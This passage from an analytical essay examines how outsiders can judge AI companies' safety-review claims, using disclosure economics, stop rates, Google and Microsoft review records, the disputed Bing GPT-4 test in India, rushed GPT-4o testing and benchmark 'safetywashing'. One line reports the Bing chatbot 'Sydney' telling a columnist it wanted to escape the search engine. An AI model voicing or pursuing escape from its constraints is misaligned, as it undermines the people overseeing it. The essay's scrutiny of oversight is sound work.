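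A numerical example shows why the message has to be vague. Suppose the quality of a company's reviews is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 100, and the company always wants readers to think it is 10 points higher than it is. If readers believed exact scores, every company would add 10 to its own, and readers would soon stop believing them. But suppose the company can say only "below 30" or "above 30". Readers will take these to mean the middle of each range, 15 or 65. A company that scores 20 wants readers to think 30, and 15 is closer to 30 than 65 is, so it truthfully says "below 30". A company that scores exactly 30 wants readers to think 40, which is 25 points from either answer, so it has no preference. Companies that score above 30 prefer to say "above 30".

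In the model, with a bias of 10 points, readers can learn only which of two ranges a company is in. With a bias of 25 points or more, they learn nothing.

How far this applies to AI companies depends on who is reading. A company that sells an AI system to a hospital shares some of the hospital's interests, because both suffer if the company overstates what the system can safely do and the hospital uses it where it fails. The company's advice to avoid certain uses is fairly believable, because giving that advice loses it sales. With investors or the general public, a company probably wants to seem as safe as possible whatever the truth, much like Sally wanting the better-paid job. A sentence such as "we take safety seriously" then has a likelihood ratio very near 1.

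Farrell and Rabin note that people seem to lie less, and to question each other less, than game theory suggests they should. This is one reason to give the unconfirmed statement about 40 cases a ratio of 1.5 instead of treating it as worthless.

### When silence counts against a company

The theory changes if a seller can prove what it says. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) uses the example of a closed box of apples. Buyers can see that the box holds between 0 and 100 apples, and the seller knows the exact number. The seller can't lie, because buyers will count the apples later, but it can say nothing or be vague.

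If the seller says nothing, a sensible buyer concludes that the box is empty, because a seller with three apples would have said "at least three". If the seller says "at least six", the buyer concludes that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said "at least seven". A seller gains nothing by being vague, so sellers state the exact number.

If four companies review 90%, 70%, 50% and 30% of the releases that need it, and none discloses its figure, readers assume the average, 60%, for each. The companies at 90% and 70% do better by proving their figures. Readers then assume an average of 40% for the other two, so the company at 50% proves its figure too. That leaves only the company at 30%, so readers can infer its figure even though it stays silent. Economists call this process unravelling.

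Milgrom reached the same result for a salesman who can hide facts about a product but can't misreport them. In his model, buyers adopt "extreme skepticism" and assume that the salesman hides only bad news, so he has no reason to hide anything. Milgrom also considered buyers who can take in only a few facts. The salesman then reports the most favourable ones, and buyers assume that the rest are no better than the weakest one he reported. Readers can reasonably treat an annual report with three or four case studies the same way, and assume that the cases the company left out are probably no more impressive than the least impressive one it included.

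A likelihood ratio can measure how strongly silence counts as evidence. In the invented example, 60% of strict companies and 10% of lax ones would publish a confirmed statement about stopped or changed cases, so 40% and 90% would not. The ratio for the missing statement is 0.4 / 0.9, or about 0.44. If a reader who has seen the count of 500 thinks there is a 53% chance that the company is strict, noticing that it published nothing about how the reviews ended should lower that estimate to about 33%, which is less than it was before the company published anything.

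That strong conclusion depends on confirmed statements being common among strict companies. If only 6% of strict companies and 1% of lax ones publish them, the ratio for a missing statement is about 0.95, and the reader's estimate falls from 53% to about 52%. A published confirmed statement would still be as strong evidence as before, because 6% is still six times 1%. Independent confirmation of such figures is currently rare among AI companies, so the smaller drop is more realistic.

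### When silence means little

The argument from silence needs several conditions, and AI companies often fail to meet them.

Grossman says that his result does not hold when disclosure is costly, and he asks readers to treat his policy conclusions with extreme caution. An account of why a company stopped a release could reveal its product plans or teach attackers how to misuse a similar system, so a strict company might keep quiet. These are weaker reasons for withholding a total than for withholding a description of a case, since it is hard to see how an attacker would use a number like 40.

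Reading silence as a bad sign also assumes that the company knows its own figure. *Certification Design with Common Values* credits Ronald Dye with showing in 1985 that if some sellers don't know their own quality, sellers of bad products can stay silent and pass for uninformed sellers. An AI company might not know its coverage if different departments keep their own records. Readers should then be slower to assume that it is hiding a bad figure. But they might fairly ask how a company can manage its reviews well without knowing how many releases went unreviewed.

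Another condition is that readers notice what is missing. In Milgrom's main model, buyers can in effect check the statement "I have reported everything I know." Outsiders can't check this for review files because they don't know what records exist. Grossman suggests a partial remedy for cases where only a few specific facts matter. A buyer can ask for those facts and easily notice a refusal. This doesn't work when buyers have no idea what to ask, as with the many possible hidden defects of a house. Outsiders can ask specific questions about an AI review's coverage and how its cases ended, but the ways a new system might fail are more like the defects of the house.

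Good news also has to be provable. Grossman contrasts the seller of apples with a doctor who says "I am the best ulcer doctor in the world," which is hard to check because "best" is too vague. "We completed 500 reviews" is more like the apple seller's claim because it is a count. But readers can't open the company's files the way a buyer can open a box of apples, and if the company hasn't defined "review", the word can be nearly as vague as "best".

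Grossman's alternative for qualities that are hard to describe or prove is a warranty, a promise to pay if something easily observed goes wrong. A lawyer who can't prove his skill can offer to charge much less if he loses. An AI company could similarly promise to compensate customers for certain failures, which would cost a lax company more than a strict one. Such a promise is harder to make for AI than for a car, because the customer and company may disagree about whether the system failed or the customer misused it.

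Finally, readers have to be sceptical enough, and experiments suggest that many aren't. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021), people played a simple game in which a sender could disclose or withhold private information. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. How much they withheld was strongly related to what they expected receivers to do, and their expectations were accurate on average. Unless they got repeated feedback, many receivers assumed the withheld information was more favourable than it was.

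In the example of the four companies, those at 50% and 30% would benefit from staying silent if readers kept assuming 60% for every silent company. The laboratory players had only a few rounds of a simple game, and investors or regulators who study a company for years may judge silence differently. But people who read safety reports seldom get the feedback that helped in the experiment, because nobody later shows them the figures a company left out. The error that Jin and colleagues found may therefore last longer outside the laboratory.

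Unravelling is also incomplete in ordinary markets. *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010), a review of the research, lists as its first theoretical issue why sellers don't disclose voluntarily as the theory predicts. Grossman's buyers assume the worst possible answer when a seller doesn't disclose, but a missing figure justifies only some suspicion and a direct question.

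### The case for publishing counts

Companies still have a reason to publish counts even if the likelihood ratio is small. In the invented example, 10% of strict companies and 20% of lax ones would not report a count. The likelihood ratio for a missing count is therefore 0.5, which lowers the reader's belief that the company is strict from 50% to 33%. Publishing the count raises that belief by only three points, but leaving it out lowers it by seventeen, because most companies of both kinds publish one.

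Counts are most useful for companies that outsiders know little about. If a reader doesn't know whether a new firm with 50 employees has any review process, a count is evidence that one exists. The reader can also then ask who did the reviews and which products they covered.

A series of counts also lets outsiders compare one year with another, as long as the company keeps the same definition. If a company reported 500 reviews one year and 100 the next while releasing more products, it would need to explain the drop. The reason might be harmless, such as merging several small reviews into one, but without the earlier count nobody outside would have known to ask. When Google left its review count out of its later annual report, readers could notice the omission only because it had published a count before.

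Perhaps the best argument for counts is that they can be proved false. If a company says it completed 500 reviews, a log with 212 entries would disprove the claim, whereas no document could disprove that the company "cares deeply about safety". A former employee, a court or a regulator might one day see that log. The legal consequences of a false figure vary, but the company at least risks embarrassment, which it wouldn't with a vague statement.

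*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* sorts most theoretical studies of direct communication into two groups. In one, following Grossman and Milgrom, speakers can withhold facts but can't lie. In the other, following Sobel and Crawford, speakers can lie without penalty, which is called cheap talk. A review count falls between the two, since a company can lie about it but takes a risk by doing so. Sobel's notes describe an intermediate model in which the penalty for a lie grows with its distance from the truth. As that penalty shrinks towards zero, the model becomes cheap talk.

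This deterrent applies only to lies, however. A company that wants a larger number can usually get one honestly by counting each meeting or form as a review. It can then publish a figure of 500 with little risk, because its log will have 500 entries. A count therefore commits a company to very little until the company says what it counts as a review. After that, an insider can check the figure against the files, which gives the company a reason to get it right.

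## Finding out whether reviews change or stop releases

Even a precisely defined count of reviews doesn't show how they ended. The simplest measure of outcomes is the stop rate, the share of reviewed cases that a company refused or withdrew because of the review. A review can also end in conditional approval, permission to release once the team makes stated changes.

Reviews can fail in two ways that outsiders may be able to detect. In an override, a company releases a system against the reviewers' advice or without the required review. In an escape, nobody overrules the reviewers, but they miss a serious fault. Google and Microsoft have published some information about review outcomes. Overrides are harder to find, and one of the best-documented allegations of one became public through a former employee and a lawsuit.

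### What Google has said about outcomes

Google gave its clearest account of outcomes alongside its smallest count. In December 2018, it wrote that most of the 100 or so cases it had reviewed were in line with the AI Principles. Some projects changed. For instance, researchers working on visual speech recognition (automated lip-reading) set out how it could assist people and where the model fell short, to reduce the risk of misuse. In "a small number" of cases, Google held something back. For example, it held back a general-purpose facial recognition service that other companies could have built into their own software, because it wanted to work through technology and policy questions first.

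"A small number" out of about 100 is probably fewer than ten, but it doesn't give a stop rate. The facial recognition example is more useful because customers could see whether Google was selling such a service.

By 2022 Google had formal categories for review outcomes, but its two accounts of them from that year don't quite match. In a blog post, Google listed approval, approval with conditions or recommendations, and non-approval. In its annual update, the least favourable result was a request for more thorough rework. A team that gets such a request may come back later and pass. Google would then have held two reviews and refused approval in one, so the stop rate would be 50% counted by review but zero counted by project, because the project still reached the public.

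Google says most of its reviews in 2022 ended in approval for launch as long as the team applied the reviewers' suggestions, so the share of releases stopped would miss most of the reviewers' influence. But some conditions are much more demanding than others. Reviewers of a dataset for studying gender mistakes in translation recommended that the researchers publish a data card, which helps later users but doesn't change the dataset. The review of Imagen, Google's image generator, led the company to stop it from generating any pictures of people. A published count of "changed" projects could include both.

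Reviews can also set conditions that apply after release. Google's Health Ethics Committee set a policy for winding down the company's Covid-19 mobility reports if events might make the data less reliable. An outsider could later check whether Google followed such a policy, provided Google published what would trigger it.

Google reported more than 500 reviews for 2023 without breaking the total down by outcome. Readers could see that the number of reviews had doubled, but not whether refusals had risen or fallen.

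### The decision to withhold Imagen

Google's most detailed account of stopping a release concerns Imagen, which it decided not to give the public without further safeguards. Its reasons were broader than those for the earlier ban on pictures of people. Google reported that human evaluators liked Imagen's pictures of people much less than its other pictures. Early tests found that the model tended to draw people with lighter skin and to match jobs to Western gender stereotypes. Even its pictures of objects and events showed social biases.

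It is harder to tell how much of this was due to the reviewers. Google credits them with spotting the dangers that led to the ban on people. It points to "small scale internal assessments" for the decision not to release, but doesn't make clear who carried them out or who decided. The researchers might have held Imagen back without any formal review. To settle this, a reader would need dated copies of the team's release plan from before the review, the reviewers' findings, and the final decision.

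The stop was also temporary. A year later, Google described weighing the risk of deepfakes and misinformation against the benefits to small businesses and creators who wanted high-quality pictures. It decided to make such technology available with strict testing, filters and other safeguards. This was arguably what a review should achieve, since the company waited until it thought it had better protections. But a stop rate would count a year-long stop the same as a permanent refusal.

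Competitors also limited the effect. Employees who tested Imagen complained about the ban on images of people partly because similar models from outside Google had no such ban. Google's caution kept its own product off the market, but people who wanted to make deepfakes could use those other models.

### Uses Microsoft turned down

Microsoft's 2026 transparency report sorts the 450 or so Sensitive Uses cases from the latest year by technology, by industry, and by whether a case was a custom project, but not by outcome. The report also includes a rule that Microsoft can't deploy another company's AI application for a use in one of Microsoft's restricted categories. This rule would stop some deployments, but the report doesn't give the number refused.

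Microsoft has described individual refusals before. In April 2019 its president, Brad Smith, told an audience at Stanford University that the company had turned down a Californian law enforcement agency that wanted facial recognition in its cars and body cameras. The agency planned to check the face of everyone its officers pulled over. According to Biometric Update's *Microsoft has turned down California agency and foreign government contracts*, Microsoft concluded that the technology's uneven accuracy would lead officers to hold women and minorities for questioning more often. Smith also said Microsoft had refused a deal in a country considered not free. A spokesman declined to name the customers, according to Claims Journal (2019).

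Microsoft later used what looks like the same case to illustrate its review programme. Biometric Update's *Microsoft outlines approach to regulating risks of its biometric tech* describes how the company refused to give a local Californian police department real-time facial recognition through body-worn and dashboard cameras. This time Microsoft's reason was that such use was "premature". Readers of both accounts could easily count two refusals.

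These examples show that Microsoft has been willing to lose some sales, but they don't show how often that happens. Refusing one customer is also a smaller step than withdrawing a product. Microsoft took a larger step in 2022, when it updated its Responsible AI Standard. In *Responsible AI investments and safeguards for facial recognition*, Microsoft announced that it was removing software that classified people by sensitive attributes and limiting access to facial recognition. Customers could confirm both changes by trying to use the service. The changes resulted from a new rule covering a whole group of products, so a count of individual reviews might not include them.

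### Why a stop rate is hard to interpret

A company's stop rate depends on the projects it reviews as well as on its reviewers. If a company did publish a stop rate of 2%, the reviewers might be approving nearly everything, the company's teams might seldom propose anything dangerous, or both.

Let b be the share of submissions that are bad, meaning that the company shouldn't release them as they stand. Let s be the share of bad submissions that the reviewers catch, and f the share of sound ones that they stop by mistake. Then:

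stop rate = bs + (1 − b)f

The first part of the formula covers bad projects that the reviewers rightly stop, and the second covers false alarms. The table shows the average results for three invented companies, each with 500 reviews. At Alder, 2% of submissions are bad, and the reviewers catch 95% of those and wrongly stop 0.1% of the rest. At Birch, 20% are bad, and the reviewers catch only 10% of those but never raise a false alarm. At Cedar, no submissions are bad, but nervous reviewers stop 2% anyway.

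| | Alder | Birch | Cedar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad submissions | 10 | 100 | 0 |
| Bad submissions stopped | 9.5 | 10 | 0 |
| Sound submissions stopped | 0.5 | 0 | 10 |
| Stop rate | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Bad submissions released | 0.5 | 90 | 0 |

All three companies could truthfully report ten stops in 500 reviews. Alder releases about one bad product every two years, while Birch releases 90 a year. Ten stops are about equally probable at each company, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1 and the figure shouldn't change a reader's opinion about which kind of company reported it.

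A stop rate alone puts very loose limits on b, the share of submissions that are bad. Even if a reader knows there are no false alarms, a 2% stop rate shows only that at least 2% of submissions were bad. The true share could be 2% with perfect reviewers, or 50% with reviewers who catch one bad project in 25. If the rate later falls from 4% to 2%, the teams may have become more careful or the reviewers less careful. Approval rates outside AI, such as those of courts and ethics boards, are hard to interpret for the same reason.

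The number of bad projects a company receives also affects how much confirmed stops reveal about its reviews. In the earlier invented example, 40 confirmed cases of stopped or changed products were fairly strong evidence of good reviews, on the assumption that a lax company would seldom have that many real cases. They would be weaker evidence at a company like Birch, which receives so many bad projects that even weak reviewers would find 40 in four years.

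### Evidence that would separate Alder from Birch

Having an expert look again at the ten stopped projects would not reveal the difference between the companies, which is in the projects they approved. About 95% of Alder's stops and all of Birch's were justified, so Birch would look slightly better.

If the expert instead picked 50 of the 490 approved projects at random, about nine of Birch's 50 would be bad, while Alder's 50 would usually include none. An expert who recognised only half of the bad projects would still find four or five at Birch. But if Birch's own reviewers rechecked the sample and were no better the second time, they would find about one and have a 40% chance of finding none. The second check therefore needs better or more independent reviewers, perhaps outside evaluators working inside the company.

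A company could also test its reviewers directly by adding projects with known faults to the ones they review. With 20 of these, Alder's reviewers would catch about 19 and Birch's about two. Adding projects known to be sound would measure false alarms and show that Cedar's reviewers raise many of them. The test works only if the reviewers can't recognise the planted projects and those projects are about as hard to judge as real ones.

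Escapes are the easiest evidence for outsiders to collect, but their value depends on how closely people look. If customers and researchers notice one in ten of the bad products that Birch releases, they will find about nine a year, and a clean record would be almost impossible. If they notice only one in a hundred, Birch has about a 40% chance of a year with no known escapes. A clean record is therefore more informative for a popular chatbot that thousands of people try to break than for a custom system in one hospital.

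Microsoft publishes some figures that come close to this. In 2025 its security response centre received more than 11,000 submissions, and over 600 of them became full AI safety or security cases. The company decided that 28% of the cases were not vulnerabilities and 7.4% were not safety harms, and it couldn't reproduce another 4.5%, which leaves about 360 cases. Microsoft classified 13% of all the cases, or about 80, as "AI-derived harm".

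Dividing these 360 cases by the nearly 2,500 reviews would not give a valid escape rate, because the two figures cover different twelve-month periods, some of the faults may be in older products, and one product may have had several faults. Microsoft also doesn't state how many of the affected products had passed a review. But it keeps records of both reviews and reported faults, so it could match them by product and publish the number of serious faults found within a year of approval.

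One of Microsoft's cases looks like an escape. Outside researchers found that attackers could use Copilot to open files without the access appearing in the audit log, which customers rely on to see who has used what. Microsoft had a second set of records, so it searched more than 90 million log entries. It found no evidence of harm to customers and fixed the problem. Microsoft explains the fault and its response well, but readers would learn more about the reviews if it had also said whether anyone had checked the audit log before release.

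### Projects that change before anyone reviews them

A review process may have some of its most useful influence before the formal review. At Google in 2022, a team could take questions to experts during office hours or ask for fairness testing well before it requested a review. The company also held workshops in which teams thought through the ethical consequences of a planned product. Google said feedback from participants in 34 of these workshops showed that the workshops had influenced product and research strategies. Participants' reports are fairly weak evidence, but such effects are plausible, and a stop rate would not capture them.

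A review process can improve while the share of projects it stops falls. Suppose a company has 500 projects, of which 50 are bad, and its reviewers catch 90% of the bad ones with no false alarms. Without early advice, they stop 45 projects, a stop rate of 9%, and five bad ones get through. If early advice leads the teams to repair 40 of the 50, the reviewers stop nine of the remaining ten. The stop rate falls to 1.8%, and only one bad project gets through.

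Strict reviewers can have the same effect without giving advice. If teams expect a refusal, they may abandon a dangerous idea or remove its worst feature before submitting it.

Teams can also respond to strict reviewers by avoiding them. If teams release the 40 bad projects without a review, the reviewers see 460 projects and stop nine, again about 2%. But the public now gets 41 bad products instead of one. An outsider who saw only the stop rate couldn't tell this company from the one whose teams repaired their projects.

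The share of projects reviewed would distinguish the two companies, because the second reviewed only 92% of its projects. A log of early consultations would also help, especially if it recorded what each team first proposed and what it later submitted. Projects that teams dropped because they expected a refusal are harder to count, since people abandon ideas for many reasons and may not write this one down.

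Automated checks outside the review process can also stop releases. The teams behind Microsoft's own customer service agent test its accuracy and safety and halt deployment if the results are too poor. An engineer may then fix the problem the same afternoon. Counting each halt as a stop would make the reviewers seem much stricter than they are.

### Who can block a release

Reviewers can find every serious problem and still change nothing if nobody has to act on their findings. At the large companies, senior executives usually make the final decision. Google sent new applications that might affect several product areas to its Advanced Technology Review Council, where Google says "senior research, product and business leaders" decided. Microsoft's president and chief technology officer lead its Responsible AI Council, which consists of vice presidents from engineering, sales and other parts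 of the business. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group advises leaders, who decide.

There is a good case for this arrangement, because a vice president can delay a major launch, which a junior ethics specialist probably can't, and executives can weigh the harm of waiting as well as the harm of releasing. But the same executives are responsible for revenue and for keeping up with competitors. Readers would learn a lot from how often the executives disagreed with the reviewers, and whether they were stricter or more lenient. A council that sometimes stopped products the reviewers had approved, rather than only loosening their conditions, would be showing real caution.

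Reviewers also need some independence from the teams they assess. Microsoft places its Responsible AI Champions inside product groups, where they can learn about a project early and suggest changes while they are still easy to make. But the Champions may find it hard to object strongly if they report to the managers whose products they review. A central team is more independent but may hear about problems later.

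Google had such a central team, called Responsible Innovation, and broke it up in January 2024. WIRED, citing four people familiar with the changes, reported that the team had lost its founder and leader, Jen Gennai, and was being restructured. Sara Tangdall, another influential member, also left that month. The opening of the WIRED story, reproduced in OODA Loop's *Google Splits Up a Key AI Ethics Watchdog*, describes the small team as Google's main internal watchdog on AI ethics. BTW Media's *Google splits up a key AI ethics watchdog* says about 90% of the staff moved to trust and safety and 10% stayed. Some employees doubted that Google could still meet its goal of developing AI responsibly. A Google spokesperson said the work would continue in a stronger form but declined to give details.

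The move was more gradual than the headlines suggest. Google had put the team in its compliance office in 2022, and in 2023 it wrote that it was merging its AI reviews into company-wide risk management. Digital Watch's *Google restructures its responsible AI innovation team* notes that trust and safety was part of the same global affairs division. Spreading reviewers through a larger organisation may bring them closer to more products, but it may also leave nobody with the standing to object to a launch on ethical grounds alone.

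The staff numbers don't show which of these happened. It would be more useful to know whether the people who moved could still refuse approval, and how many refusals there were in the year before the break-up and the year after. Before the break-up, Google had not published whether these people could refuse approval or how often they did, so outsiders had no baseline for judging the spokesperson's claim.

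In October 2024, Miles Brundage announced that OpenAI was disbanding the AGI Readiness team he led and moving its staff to other teams, Fortune (2024) reported. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do anything a human can.

### The Bing test in India

Microsoft and OpenAI have had a joint Deployment Safety Board for their most capable models. Microsoft said in a 2023 policy document that the two companies had set up the board's processes in 2021. Models that reached certain capability thresholds needed a review before their first release and before any later deployment, and several models, including GPT-4, had gone through this process.

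In a June 2024 New York Times story, republished by NZ Herald, former OpenAI governance researcher Daniel Kokotajlo said that Microsoft began quietly testing a new version of Bing in India in 2022. Some OpenAI employees believed that it contained a version of GPT-4, which was then unreleased. Kokotajlo had been told that Microsoft didn't have the safety board's approval. He said the board learned of the test from reports that Bing was behaving strangely towards users, and then did nothing to stop the wider release.

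Microsoft's spokesman, Frank Shaw, disputed this at the time. He said the Indian tests had not used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model, and that a predecessor of the safety board had approved the first release based on GPT-4 in early 2023. Semafor's *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft’s rogue chatbot Sydney* quotes a similar Microsoft statement from February 2023, which described tests in India since late 2020 of a chat feature "based on earlier models". OpenAI's spokeswoman, Lindsey Held, answered the whistleblowers' wider criticism by saying the company was proud of its safety record and believed in its scientific approach to risk.

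Later evidence supports Kokotajlo on the main point. In 2026, Rosie Campbell, another former OpenAI employee, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. She said Microsoft had deployed a version of GPT-4 in India through Bing before the safety board had evaluated it, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope*. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of a book excerpt by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey, also describes a test of GPT-4 in India without the committee's approval, and adds that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, didn't tell the company's board of directors about it.

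None of these accounts is ideal. Kokotajlo was repeating what others had told him, and Hagey relied on insiders, some of whom may have been on one side of a bitter dispute. Still, Campbell and Kokotajlo both had something at stake. Campbell was testifying in court, where a false statement can have serious consequences, and Kokotajlo had put shares worth about $1.7 million at risk by refusing to sign a promise not to criticise OpenAI. Together, the accounts make it likely that the test went ahead without the required review.

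Other testimony from the same case is harder to match to a particular release. Particle.news' *Mira Murati Testifies Sam Altman Misled Her on Safety Review* reported that Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, said Altman had not been truthful about whether a new model needed to go to the safety board. Tasha McCauley, a former director, testified that he had wrongly claimed that OpenAI's lawyers considered a review unnecessary. According to Sarkari Forms, she was describing the launch of GPT-4 Turbo in India, but that was a later model, so this account may combine two separate events. Hagey also writes that in the winter of 2022 Altman told the directors that the joint committee had approved three "somewhat controversial" improvements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, one of the directors, later learned that it had approved only one.

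The Indian test itself may have done little damage. Campbell said the model didn't present a huge risk, and that she cared about the precedent because later models would be more powerful. When OpenAI's lawyers questioned her, she also agreed that the company's approach to safety was better than that of xAI, Musk's own AI company, though she called this opinion speculative.

But the test did produce warnings. Users in India appear to have encountered the Bing chatbot's faults months before the wider release, according to Fortune (2023). In February 2023 the chatbot told a New York Times columnist that its name was Sydney, it wanted to escape the search engine, and it was in love with him. OpenAI had also warned Microsoft about the risks of building a chatbot on the unreleased model, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Business Standard's *Microsoft rushed Bing AI co-pilot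 despite warnings from OpenAI*.

NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Turmoil at OpenAI Points to Dangers of Testing Generative Artificial Intelligence* quotes a February 2023 interview in which Microsoft vice president Yusuf Mehdi defended testing with the public, saying "you can't build the perfect product in a lab". This is partly right, since ordinary users do things that testers never think of. But a public test protects later users only if the reviewers see the results and can act on them before the next stage. If Kokotajlo's account is accurate, the board saw the reports and let the release continue.

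A review count would not reveal any of this. GPT-4 went through the safety board's process, as Microsoft wrote, so it would add one to the total whether the review came before or after the test in India. To detect this kind of override, a reader needs to know the date each product's review ended and the date someone outside the company first used the product.

### Nine days for GPT-4o

Reviewers may have formal authority but too little time to use it. OpenAI's staff had nine days to test the safety of GPT-4o before its launch in May 2024, according to people who spoke to Fortune. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that testers sometimes had less than a week for a new model, compared with six months for GPT-4. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reports that one tester called this "reckless".

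In a Washington Post story that Sun Journal republished, an OpenAI representative gave a fuller account of the GPT-4o launch. He knew the schedule would be tight, so in April he and the company's leaders agreed that OpenAI would launch an earlier, already tested version of GPT-4o if the tests found anything alarming. The team held practice runs for a few weeks and arranged for human evaluators in several cities to be ready, which cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. He also said the team had the full support of top executives.

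The fallback plan is the most reassuring part of this. Reviewers find it easier to refuse a model if the company has something else to launch on the same day, because the refusal is much less disruptive. The practice runs also added work beyond the nine days of testing. But preparation doesn't give testers more time to follow up an unexpected result. If a problem appears on the eighth day, they have one day to decide whether it is serious.

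OpenAI launched GPT-4o on schedule, which could have several explanations. The tests may have found nothing alarming, the testers may have run out of time, or they may have judged a problem too small to justify the fallback. A short record written before the tests, stating which results would trigger the fallback, would let someone check the decision afterwards.

### How delays and overrides become known

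Delays are hard to recognise from outside, because companies seldom announce release dates early enough for anyone to notice a change. In 2026, for example, Microsoft offered its general-purpose model MAI-Thinking-1 to selected customers before a public preview in August, and in May it opened Copilot Health to selected adults in the United States. Microsoft presents the first limited release as part of a responsible release process and the second as a way to collect feedback and improve the product. Without the original plans, readers can't tell whether reviewers delayed either product or the company had always intended to release it in stages.

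Outsiders depend heavily on employees to learn about overrides. Kokotajlo said that OpenAI's safety procedures, including the joint board, rarely seemed to slow anything down. His statement is an insider's rough estimate of a stop rate and is as ambiguous as a measured rate would be, although he had also seen some of the products and thought the company should have been more careful.

Until 2024, OpenAI's standard paperwork for departing employees included a promise not to criticise the company, and those who refused to sign could lose their vested shares. After Vox reported this in May, OpenAI said it had never taken back anyone's shares and would drop the clause and release former employees from it. The lack of reported overrides before then is weak evidence that there were none, since the people who knew most had a strong financial reason to keep quiet.

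OpenAI also said that employees could raise concerns through an anonymous hotline, and Microsoft has since updated its whistleblower policy to cover concerns about AI. Companies can use internal channels like these to fix problems without publicity, which is often the best result for everyone. But outsiders have nothing to examine unless the company publishes how many reports concerned a skipped or overruled review and what it did about them.

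## Judging counts of papers and statements of principles

AI companies also support their safety claims by citing the number of research papers they have published and the ethical principles they have adopted. Outsiders can read both in full, which they can't do with review files. But they still have to work out whether the papers concern the company's own products and whether the principles rule out anything the company might do.

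### What gets a paper onto the list

Google reported that it published 166 responsible AI papers in 2022. It also said that early that year it had compiled a public collection of more than 200 papers on the subject. Google's *Responsible AI Progress Report* (February 2025) gives a total of more than 300.

These figures are hard to reconcile. If the 166 papers were additional to the collection, Google had more than 366 by the end of 2022, and "more than 300" would be an oddly low figure for the total two years later. If the collection already included all 166, Google added only about 100 papers in the next two years, after publishing 166 in one. Either is possible, but it seems more likely that Google counted different things.

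Google gives no rule for which papers count toward its 300. In one place it describes them as covering "AI responsibility and safety topics". In another it describes them as the product of its risk research, which covers new AI capabilities, emerging risks and misuse. The second description is narrower, and one of the topics Google listed for 2022, new ways of prototyping "human-centered AI", fits the first better.

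The best available guide to the 300 papers is a list of 19 recent publications in the 2025 report. The list includes studies of red-teaming and of bias in medical answers, the technical report for Imagen 3, a policy essay on AI for science, and a post from Google's security blog. Google doesn't say whether all 19 are among the 300. If they are, Google uses "paper" loosely enough to include a policy essay and a blog post.

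A public list would settle most of this. The 2022 collection was a filter on Google's publications page, so anyone could count the papers. By February 2026, Google no longer gave a total and instead named individual papers that readers could look up, such as a March 2025 framework for testing how well AI systems can carry out cyberattacks.

### Three questions to ask about a paper

When a company offers a paper as reassurance, a reader can ask:

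- Does it concern a system the company has released or is considering for release?
- Does it report results that are unfavourable to the company?
- Did the company cite it in a decision about a release?

Much good safety research isn't about any current product. In December 2025, Google's researchers examined the risks that could arise if many specialised agents together matched the full range of human abilities. That work may prove important, but it doesn't show whether this year's chatbot is safe.

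Unfavourable results are informative because a lax company has less reason to publish them. A link between a paper and a release decision shows that somebody used the research. Google writes that the work behind its 300 papers "directly informs" its launch evaluations, but doesn't link any of them to a specific launch.

The progress report's account of AlphaFold 3, a model that predicts the structure of biological molecules, comes closer. Google consulted more than 50 outside experts in fields such as virology and national security about whether the model could help someone cause harm. A council of senior staff then reviewed the assessment, which compared AlphaFold 3 with other biology tools already available. So the work concerned a real system and reached people with authority over it. But the report doesn't give the assessment's findings, so readers can't tell whether any were unfavourable.

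Google's findings of stereotyping in the first Imagen model do better on this test, because they contributed to the company's decision to withhold the model. The question about released systems has to include systems a company considered releasing, or the test would exclude research that stopped a release.

A company can publish many papers and still leave out the information a reader most needs. In April 2025, two months after Google published the figure of 300, Fortune (2025) reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro was available without a model card. A spokesperson said that the model had been tested before release and that a report was "forthcoming". A week later, Google still hadn't published the card. For someone deciding whether to use Gemini 2.5 Pro, the card would have been more useful than most of the 300 papers. OpenAI had also published the equivalent document for its Deep Research model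 weeks late.

### When a more capable model looks like safety progress

Many safety papers report scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks for comparing models. A higher score may come from safety work or simply from a more capable model. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) uses its title to mean presenting capability gains as safety progress, and measures which benchmarks make this possible.

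Ren and colleagues took the scores of 26 chat models on 12 ordinary capability tests, including mathematics and medical questions. They used a statistical technique called principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of these scores on which the models differed most. That combination captured about 71% of the variation, and they used each model's value on it as its capability score. They then compared each safety benchmark's ranking of the models, where a higher score always meant a safer model, with the ranking by capability. A correlation of 100% means the two rankings are identical, 0% means they are unrelated, and −100% means one reverses the other.

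| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | giving answers people prefer | 78.7% |
| BBQ, disambiguated | bias, when the text contains the answer | 76.8% |
| BBQ, ambiguous | bias, when the text doesn't contain the answer | −37.3% |
| Human Jailbreaks | resisting prompts that people wrote to defeat safety rules | −31.4% |
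| Sycophancy | not simply repeating the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

For comparison, the capability tests correlated with one another at 67.5% on average. ETHICS and TruthfulQA therefore ranked the models much as another capability test would. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks they studied were closely tied to capability.

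The negative figures matter just as much. A company that trained a larger model could expect a better TruthfulQA score and a worse WMDP score, and publishing only the first would make the model seem safer overall. Ren and colleagues criticised Google DeepMind for reporting the disambiguated half of BBQ as a safety result. BBQ includes those questions for comparison with the ambiguous ones, and a model can answer them by reading carefully.

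The choice of formula can have the same effect. A model is well calibrated if it is right 70% of the time when it says it is 70% sure. Researchers often measure this with the Brier score, where lower is better, but that score also rewards accuracy. For a model that always reports the same confidence *c* and is right with probability *p*, it equals:

(*c* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*)

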